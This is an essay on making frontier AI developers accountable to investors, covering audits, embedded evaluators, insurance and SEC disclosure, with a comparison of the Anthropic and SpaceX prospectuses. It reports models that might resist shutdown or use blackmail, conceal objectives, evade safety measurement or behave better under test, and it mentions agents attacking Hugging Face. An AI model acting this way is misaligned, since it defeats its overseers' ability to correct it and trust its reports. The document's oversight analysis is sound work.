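Large investors can still gain leverage when enough of them want the same thing. OpenAI's investors made their money conditional on a new corporate structure, and the company adopted one. A lead investor can also secure safety terms for smaller investors if the agreement covers everyone in the round. Shared wording would make such terms easier to negotiate. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, publishes model financing contracts that startup lawyers often use as a starting point, and it could add an optional safety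 schedule. Cloud providers may have more leverage than any fund, because a developer can replace an investor more quickly than a data center.

Damages are a weak remedy even for ordinary breaches. An investor who owns 10 percent of a developer and wins $100 million from it bears about $10 million of the cost through its own shares. The other shareholders, who may have believed the same false statement, bear the rest. After a catastrophe, the developer might have no money left to pay. A right to sell the shares back to the company could also fail, because Delaware law forbids buybacks that would impair a company's capital. The useful remedies, such as a withheld payment or an outside review, take effect before serious harm. Even these would normally give no rights to people injured by a model.

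The public may also never hear what investors learn. Contracts can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to publish a summary of each test, or by letting investors pass safety reports to regulators. SEC rules already forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. But many safety problems don't violate securities law, so the contract would need its own confidentiality exception for them.

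Strict terms could also make developers less candid by giving them more legal reasons to say little and test less. A developer might even list so many trivial exceptions in the disclosure schedule that investors overlook the serious ones. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors came in a risk report that, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against publishing so much if each admission had allowed investors to demand their money back.

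Better drafting can reduce this danger. The contract can name the tests the developer must run, so that the developer gains nothing by avoiding them, and can require it to rank the exceptions by severity. It can also protect developers that report problems promptly and in good faith. The harshest consequences would then fall on developers that hid known problems, although investors would first have to discover the concealment.

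## Independent audits, embedded evaluators and insurance

A contract can make a developer liable for a false answer, but someone still has to discover that the answer was false. Few investors or business customers have the staff to search a developer's logs, and few developers would let them. An independent auditor can search the logs and give investors and customers a conclusion without revealing the developer's confidential information.

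### From a claim to an assured claim

In the earlier example, a developer claims to run its filter against biological weapons on every conversation. To audit that claim, the auditor needs a criterion, meaning a standard precise enough that the developer could fail it. The criterion might be that the filter ran on more than 99.9 percent of conversations in June, across every product and every group of users.

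The auditor also needs access to evidence that could prove the claim wrong, such as server logs. Say it draws 3,000 conversations at random and finds that the filter ran on all of them. If the filter had really missed one conversation in a thousand, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore conclude with roughly 95 percent confidence that the developer met the criterion.

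This conclusion covers only the logs the auditor sampled. An auditor who received only Anthropic's customer logs could have confirmed such a claim without learning about the contractors' unfiltered chats.

An investor that only receives a copy of an auditor's report may have no claim against the auditor for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that an accounting firm that certified a false balance sheet was not liable for ordinary negligence to a lender with which it had no contract. Some states have since relaxed this rule. An investor can ask the auditor to address the report to it, or to sign a letter accepting that the investor will rely on the findings.

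### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Independent experts with access to confidential information would check what a developer says about safety and security, and compare its practices with outside standards. Some of the co-authors work for groups that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if auditing spread.

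The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The cost estimates are, by the researchers' own account, very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Intentional concealment; undisclosed models; capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out |
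| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of incidents and release decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in systems they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages on safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
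| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. It might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers use. An AAL-4 audit would have to convince a reader who assumes the company is cheating, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

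Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An ordinary investor is unlikely to get this much information from a data room.

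The plan recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 no earlier than 2027 and only with significant investment. Cost should not stop the largest developers from being audited. A $1 million audit would equal about 0.0015 percent of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, but 5 percent of a startup's $20 million funding round.

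Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because they can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the developer. The company may run riskier models internally, or relax a filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm once a customer connects it to other software. The developer may also protect its public service well but store its model weights on insecure servers.

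Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

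### Standards as well as promises

Auditors could check whether a developer's safety claims are true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes roughly this for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify the developer's claims and report the results publicly. This gives evaluators a clear task, and a developer can't easily object to being checked against its own claims.

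A weakness of auditing developers' own claims is that the developers choose the wording. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying a vague claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", achieves little. A developer that promises a specific failure rate could fail its audit while a vaguer competitor passes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also apply outside criteria from regulation, international standards and good industry practice.

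No widely accepted standard is detailed enough yet, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They also worry that companies would learn to meet the literal requirements of a fixed standard without becoming safer. Until better standards exist, an investor can get some of the benefit by writing a precise claim into its contract and requiring an audit of that claim.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

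In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving this access to a team from METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

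This is probably closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, because AAL-3 requires full access to the models. METR does meet one condition of AAL-3, that the money must not come from the company under audit. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate models and test whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays for that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025.

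In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's fees may matter little to a company as large as Accenture, but Accenture still has a reason to please Anthropic because the two are business partners. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing the use of embedded evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

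*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

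Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks after Altman's pledge, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive company information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

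Both companies choose their own evaluators. Neither appears to have promised investors or business customers a fuller report than the public gets, so those who want one would have to negotiate for it. Even the public report could help smaller investors, who would otherwise depend on the lead investor's private inquiries.

### State laws and the White House accord

Illinois will require annual independent audits under SB 315 from 2028. These are compliance audits, so they can be only as demanding as the rules they enforce. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require a developer to have safety policies. The Illinois auditors may therefore spend much of their time checking whether a company follows its own framework. In compliance audits, the company usually hires and pays the auditor. The audit's main purpose is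 to inform the state, so investors who want the full report should probably ask for it in their contracts.

Two California measures concern AI auditors. Under the approach in SB 813, the state approves private organizations to assess developers that volunteer. An early version of the bill offered those developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues caution against this kind of bargain because a broad legal shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off. AB 1405 covers a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An investor could use such a registry to check an auditor's status, but not to read its findings.

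In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to partner with an independent external auditor "or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own partner. On that wording, a developer could plausibly comply by hiring one firm to test one model, and investors would learn little about the rest of the company. Anthropic (2026) has gone further by proposing that governments require developers to hire external evaluators.

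### What a certificate shows

A certificate states that a company or product met a standard when it was audited. The certificate that AI companies advertise most is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how an organization manages AI. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and corrects problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check each year.

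ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum failure rate for safeguards or a limit on dangerous capabilities. A developer could follow the standard and still release a model that another developer would hold back. As with a SOC 2 report, the certificate's scope may leave out research systems or some products. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has a working process for managing risk, but it provides almost no evidence about how a given model behaves.

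AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines certification with insurance. It includes technical tests of the agent, repeated at least quarterly, so an AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence about a product's behavior. But the certificate covers the agent only in the configuration tested. A bank that buys a certified customer service agent learns very little from the certificate about how the developer of the underlying model runs its experiments.

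### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer has a financial reason to get its assessment right, because it pays when it is wrong. Before it sells a policy, it can question the company, inspect its systems or demand an audit, and set the price and exclusions accordingly. It can also monitor the company after the sale. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of car insurers, which fund safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

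A company that lies to an insurer can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over an allegedly false statement about its login security. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An AI developer that lied about its safeguards could likewise lose its cover when it most needed the money.

Audits could make this kind of insurance easier to sell. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses up a $300 million policy, and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premiums are $3 million and $15 million. An insurer that can't tell the two apart would have to charge both the average, $9 million. The careful developer might then refuse to buy, leaving the insurer with only the careless one. An audit that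 proves its carefulness is worth up to $6 million a year to the careful developer, well above the lowest cost estimate for AAL-2.

The same example shows why insurers may do little about the largest risks. If the accident costs $40 billion, the policy covers less than 1 percent of the damage. An inspection that cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point saves the insurer an average of $1.5 million a year but prevents $200 million of expected harm. The insurer has no financial reason to spend more than $1.5 million on the inspection, even though society would benefit from spending $100 million on it.

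The $300 million is realistic, since Semafor gives that amount as the upper figure in disputed reports of OpenAI's insurance cover for emerging AI risks. CBS News reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company has legal reasons to stress such a gap in a prospectus, so the warning is not independent evidence of what insurers can cover.

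CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI when they renew ordinary business policies. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns that restricting access to a model can keep out the people insurers rely on to evaluate it. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Mythos model because of its reported skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without evaluators' tests, insurers would be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both", according to Gallagher's report, as quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

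Insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks. EconoFact notes that they lacked reliable data on past losses and that assessing a client could require deep expertise and intrusive access to its systems. Semafor reports that after heavy losses in the 2010s, they largely adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better data. But cyber insurers could learn from thousands of claims, and insurers covering AI can't wait for a series of catastrophes to calibrate their premiums.

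Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how insurers can counter this, and treats their effort as depending on the type of customer and risk. It also discusses whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. A developer that expects a government rescue has little reason to buy insurance or accept an insurer's conditions.

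Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for everyday failures of AI products, not for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to their industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that this cap ensures quick compensation up to that amount but does not limit the harm itself.

### Money, timing and secrecy

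The most serious objection to private audits is that an auditor may be lenient with a company that pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered.

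Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for AI audits, but don't yet recommend one. Donations are another option. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs developers to give it access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew that access. A law requiring developers to admit auditors would reduce this pressure on auditors more than any change in who pays them.

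There are also too few auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time at specialized organizations evaluating frontier AI safety. To add capacity, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to do some of the work. Until there are more auditors, readers of an audit should check which parts of the company it covered.

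Critics can also object that the tests are immature. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and a public test may have leaked into its training data. Auditors can't fix these flaws, but much of their work doesn't depend on the quality of the tests. They can often use records and interviews to establish whether a developer ran a promised test, recorded an escape or overruled its safety staff.

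A sound audit conclusion can become outdated within days because developers frequently change models, filters and the tools that models can use. Brundage and colleagues would tie each finding to conditions such as the model version and safety settings, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them changed. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor the running service. There is no agreed standard for how large a change should trigger a new audit, so an investor's contract would need to define this.

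Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets, and auditors are attractive targets for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company devices or on site, as merger advisers do when they handle a competitor's confidential data.

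Technical protections for confidential information are less advanced. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that lets an evaluator run tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Disputes over publication are harder to solve, because a detail the developer considers a trade secret may be needed to judge a risk. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic had since become more open. An investor reading a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage hides a training method or a bad result. METR's right to challenge Anthropic's redactions in public helps, because the investor can at least learn that someone who read the passage thought it should have stayed in.

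## Extending public-company disclosure to private developers

Reporting forms, contract terms and most audits depend on the developer's agreement. Lawmakers could instead require large private developers to make the same public disclosures as listed companies, and add AI to the required subjects. Strauss and colleagues proposed this in October 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private.

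### An incident report and an annual section

The plan copies the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules. Under those rules, a listed company must report a cyber incident on Form 8-K, a short public notice of a major event, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must also explain in its annual report how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them. Strauss and colleagues want the same two requirements for AI. They also want SEC guidance on which AI events are material, more fraud cases against companies that lie about AI, and changes to the law that lets very large companies stay private.

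Guidance is the easiest of these to adopt. It doesn't bind companies, but it strongly influences what they file. Strauss and colleagues propose that it list events such as systemic model failures, major outages, the loss of a third-party model that a product depends on, and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies would also track measures such as how often a model produces harmful output and how often users get around its safeguards. If one of these measures moved well outside its usual range, the company's lawyers would consider whether to file an 8-K.

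No public account of a private financing document includes numbers like these. But under the plan, a company would only have to track them internally, and would publish one only if a change in it mattered to investors.

The new 8-K item has a similar limit. A company would have to report a failed safeguard only if it had a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. OpenAI maintained that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not affect its customers' data or its services. If OpenAI had been a listed company under this rule, its lawyers could have argued in July that it didn't have to file, though that would have been much harder to argue in November, after California sued. Other lawyers might have replied that an attack on another company creates serious legal exposure from the first day, so whether OpenAI filed would have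 depended on which lawyers were advising it.

The annual section would describe how a company tests and monitors its AI systems, introduces changes and responds to failures. It would name the managers and directors responsible, and the outside models, data and cloud providers the company relies on. Companies would label the main facts with standard machine-readable tags so analysts could compare hundreds of reports quickly.

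Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, to show that current filings fall short. Companies used them mostly to announce deals and financial results, and seldom mentioned safety. A language model classified the tone of the filings that had enough text, rating 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Tone is a rough measure, because a company can describe a failure in positive terms. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company made only 9 to 14 of these filings each, which is why Strauss and colleagues consider the annual section especially important for the largest companies.

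They conclude that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", because companies now report incidents faster and more comparably. They partly credit enforcement. In October 2024, for example, the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and both were still in office at the end of 2025, so the SEC may be less willing to bring such cases now.

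Early on, some companies used the rule's new item to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to stop, because investors might mistake minor incidents for serious ones. This would probably be a bigger problem for AI, because developers have no common definition of a loss of control, while security teams broadly agree on what an intrusion is.

### Who counts as a shareholder

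A private company has to register its shares with the SEC and file public reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and enough shareholders "of record", even if it never sells shares to the public. In 2012, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act raised the required number of shareholders from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, whichever the company reaches first.

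The same law stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a fund set up to hold shares in one company, counts as a single shareholder no matter how many people invest through it.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical developer with 1,200 accredited investors, 300 other investors, 3,000 employees paid in shares, and 40 SPVs with 100 investors each.

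| Group | Counted before 2012 | Counted today | Counted under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited investors | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other direct investors | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Employees paid in shares | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 3,000 |
| Investors through SPVs | 40 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 1,540 | 5,500 to 8,500 |
| Must it register? | Yes | No | Yes |

About 5,500 people other than employees have money in this developer, but it can stay private because only 1,540 of them count under the law. The last column gives a range because Strauss and colleagues would narrow the exemption for employees but don't specify by how much.

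They describe their plan as reversing the changes of 2012, and note that companies such as Google and Facebook had to go public as they grew under the old rules. But counting the people behind an SPV would go beyond the old rules, which also treated a fund as one shareholder. In 2011 Goldman Sachs created such a fund so that its clients could invest in Facebook. The SEC can already count the people behind a fund if the company knows that the fund's main purpose is to get around the limit, though this is hard to prove. Only Congress can lower the 2,000-shareholder limit, because it is set by statute, but the SEC could change the definition of a shareholder of record by itself.

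Strauss and colleagues also suggest capping what a company can raise under Regulation D, the usual exemption for private placements, before it has to start reporting. Their example is $1 billion raised over the company's lifetime, or 250 shareholders. The cap would probably cover Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab as well as OpenAI. It might not cover Mistral, because the French company could raise most of its money outside the United States.

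A cap on fundraising would also apply to a payments company or a battery maker, and would miss a developer that built a dangerous model with $300 million. Strauss and colleagues accept this because they want oversight to depend on a company's economic effects, not on what they call "arbitrary technical thresholds". That principle is reasonable for investor protection, but it makes the plan a poor substitute for laws such as SB 53, which apply to developers because of the models they train.

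Now that Anthropic and xAI's parent company are listed, a new AI section in annual reports would cover them without a change to the shareholder count. OpenAI would still be exempt while it stayed private, which would give it another reason not to list. Lawmakers who want disclosure from every frontier developer would therefore have to adopt rules for private and listed companies at the same time.

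### The SEC's response

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee took up AI disclosure two months after Strauss and colleagues published their plan. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee was worried about a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare.

According to PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025), the committee's draft would have required companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose any board oversight of it, and report how they use it, including any material effects on their operations and customers. PLI also reports that the guidance would have become part of existing disclosure items, which cover a company's business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity, and management's discussion of its results.

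The committee adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions (SEC Investor Advisory Committee, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called it "very helpful" (Mondo Visione, *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025).

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had rejected the idea before the committee voted. Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, said that investors could rely on the existing rules, which require companies to disclose anything material about AI. He wanted the agency to resist writing detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. He was speaking for himself, not the SEC, but the chairman largely controls which rules the agency works on. Two days earlier he had complained that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized"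 disclosure for social and political ends, according to PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*.

The recommendation would have done little for safety even if he had welcomed it. The committee was thinking of all companies that use AI, so a bank with a customer service chatbot would answer the same three questions as a company that trains frontier models. None of the questions covers dangerous capabilities, loss of control or security against theft. Strauss and colleagues come closer to covering these risks with their list of incidents and warning signs.

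Atkins's position is testable, because if the existing rules are enough, a frontier developer's prospectus should already contain what investors need to know about safety.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses

SpaceX submitted its prospectus to the SEC confidentially on 1 April 2026 and published it on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic published its own prospectus on 26 October. In each case the public had a little over three weeks to read it before trading began.

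Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, and SpaceX 38 of more than 250, according to an AP story carried by KSAT. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover the risks of rockets, satellites and a social network. But page counts are a poor guide to quality, since a long section can be repetitive. Investors can learn more from what each company wrote on a given subject, and whether it described a danger or gave evidence of what it does about it.

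Anthropic named malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as forms of misuse, and warned that harm in biology could be worse, according to Nolan. It conceded that people could get around its filters and monitoring, and that these could become outdated or be disabled by accident. How carefully it verifies customers also depends on how they get access to its models, NDTV Profit reports. This identifies a specific weak point for investors, who can then ask which channels have the weakest checks and how many customers use them.

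SpaceX was more specific about its products. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it told investors that its chatbot Grok has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and warned that these modes carry "heightened risks", including explicit images of people who had not consented. In effect, it was telling investors that it sells some features because they are less restrained, and that this could lead to lawsuits, fines and the loss of app store distribution.

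Anthropic said far more about loss of control. It warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News. It also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment and pass its flaws on to later models.

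The most informative passage may be one Nolan reports about measurement. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This affects how much investors should trust the company's future test results. The disclosure would be even more useful if Anthropic showed how far its measurements had already deteriorated.

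SpaceX's risk factors mention "AI deception" in a long list of hazards that also includes defamation and export controls. A passage on computer security adds prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), other problems with AI agents, and theft of model weights. An investor would learn that the company is aware of these dangers, but not how likely it thinks they are.

### Where the filings give facts

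Both companies were more specific about past events. Anthropic described the hacking campaign of September 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company cited "the recent cybersecurity incidents" as examples of what AI autonomy can lead to. SpaceX disclosed investigations and proposed class actions over claims that people had used its AI products to make sexualized images of children and nonconsensual explicit images. It acknowledged that it had already lost access to some markets. It also described an Irish inquiry into how Grok handles personal data and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

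*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses by December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualized images from Grok. Accounting rules require a company to record such a provision when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The figure covers several disputes, so it doesn't show how much SpaceX expects Grok's images to cost. It is still the closest either prospectus comes to a dollar estimate for a safety failure, and SpaceX disclosed it because of an accounting rule, not the rule on risk factors.

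The passages on rockets show what disclosure can look like under more precise rules. SpaceX told investors that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had declared mishaps after several test flights of its Starship rocket, including the twelfth. Each time, SpaceX had to investigate and could not fly again until the FAA was satisfied that the problem did not threaten public safety. Investors can check these mishaps against public records because a regulator defines the term and decides when it applies. No comparable federal agency declares AI mishaps, so developers largely decide for themselves which events to call incidents.

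Securities rules also make companies explain who controls them. SpaceX disclosed on the cover of its prospectus that Elon Musk would be able to elect a majority of the board through shares with ten votes each, and that it planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. If SpaceX's engineers wanted to delay a model and Musk did not, other shareholders would have little power to support the engineers.

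According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and was meant to help keep the company to its mission. It would take control once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

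Anthropic's statements about testing are weaker evidence. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic promised to keep testing models before release and mentioned guardrails and programs that give trusted users wider access. The company described the choice to release a model as a judgment call that it might get wrong. Its system cards contain much more detail, including results. A prospectus mainly adds stricter liability for false statements.

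Readers of a public filing can also point out what is missing. SOC Investment Group, which speaks for investors, asked why SpaceX had not reported testing whether its AI business had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group planned to check whether SEC staff had asked the same question in their comments on the filing, which the agency publishes after an offering. SOC's question was about accounting, but an investor could ask about missing safety tests in the same way. Nobody outside a private funding round can do this, because they have neither the document nor the regulator's questions.

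The table compares the two prospectuses with the private document OpenAI gave prospective investors in early 2026. "Unknown" means that CNBC, which saw the private document, did not report on the subject.

| Subject | Anthropic's prospectus | SpaceX's prospectus | OpenAI's private document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks and weapons; filters may fail; customer checks vary | Grok's less restrained modes; explicit images without consent | Unknown |
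| Loss of control | Resistance to shutdown; concealment; flaws passed on to later models | "AI deception" and problems with agents, in lists of hazards | Unknown |
| Incidents and lawsuits | Hacking campaign of 2025; recent cybersecurity incidents | Investigations, proposed class actions and lost markets | At least 14 lawsuits over harm to users |
| Testing and safeguards | Promise to keep testing; measurement may get worse | Federal inquiry into how companies evaluate companion chatbots | "Industry-leading" safeguards; testing unknown |
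| Control of the company | Founders, with a role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elon Musk | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
| Relations with government | Retaliation for its views on safety | Customers may see it as too close to the US government | Unknown |

The unknown cells make OpenAI's document look worse than it may be, because CNBC's news story was not a full inventory of its contents. The two public documents suggest that investors get usable answers when a rule requires a defined fact, such as who holds the votes or how much money the company has set aside, but get warnings when a rule requires disclosure of risks. Atkins is right that existing rules bring out a great deal about AI, but investors who want test results or a full count of incidents would need a rule that requires them.

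### Too alarming or too calm?

Nolan called Anthropic's risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger by treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and by mentioning existential risk in the passive voice, without saying who would cause it.

Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with those of most companies, which don't mention human extinction. Mowshowitz, however, was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A reader who knew that estimate would find "could pose" mild.

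Mowshowitz also drew attention to the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic intends to have its models build better models, claims it will lose to competitors if it doesn't manage this, and would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. These points are more useful to an investor than the word "existential" because they show what the company would probably do when safety and speed conflict. An investor would have to connect them with the risk factors, where Anthropic warns that models could improve too quickly for it to evaluate them.

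### A second prospectus for the public

A prospectus is meant to tell investors what they might lose, so even a perfect one would cover only part of the harm that AI can do. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic discussed job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as financial risks to the company. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to everyone else.

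Chakravorti models his proposed Public Risk Statement on a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam, which covers how severe each risk is, who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. By his account, Anthropic's prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose skills they no longer practice. A Public Risk Statement would explain who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders also need this information, because the productivity gains Anthropic's customers pay for may look smaller after subtracting the cost of checking.

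Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives him a legal starting point. Delaware requires such corporations to issue regular statements about their public benefit, and he complains that Anthropic's disclosures on the subject describe effort instead of results.

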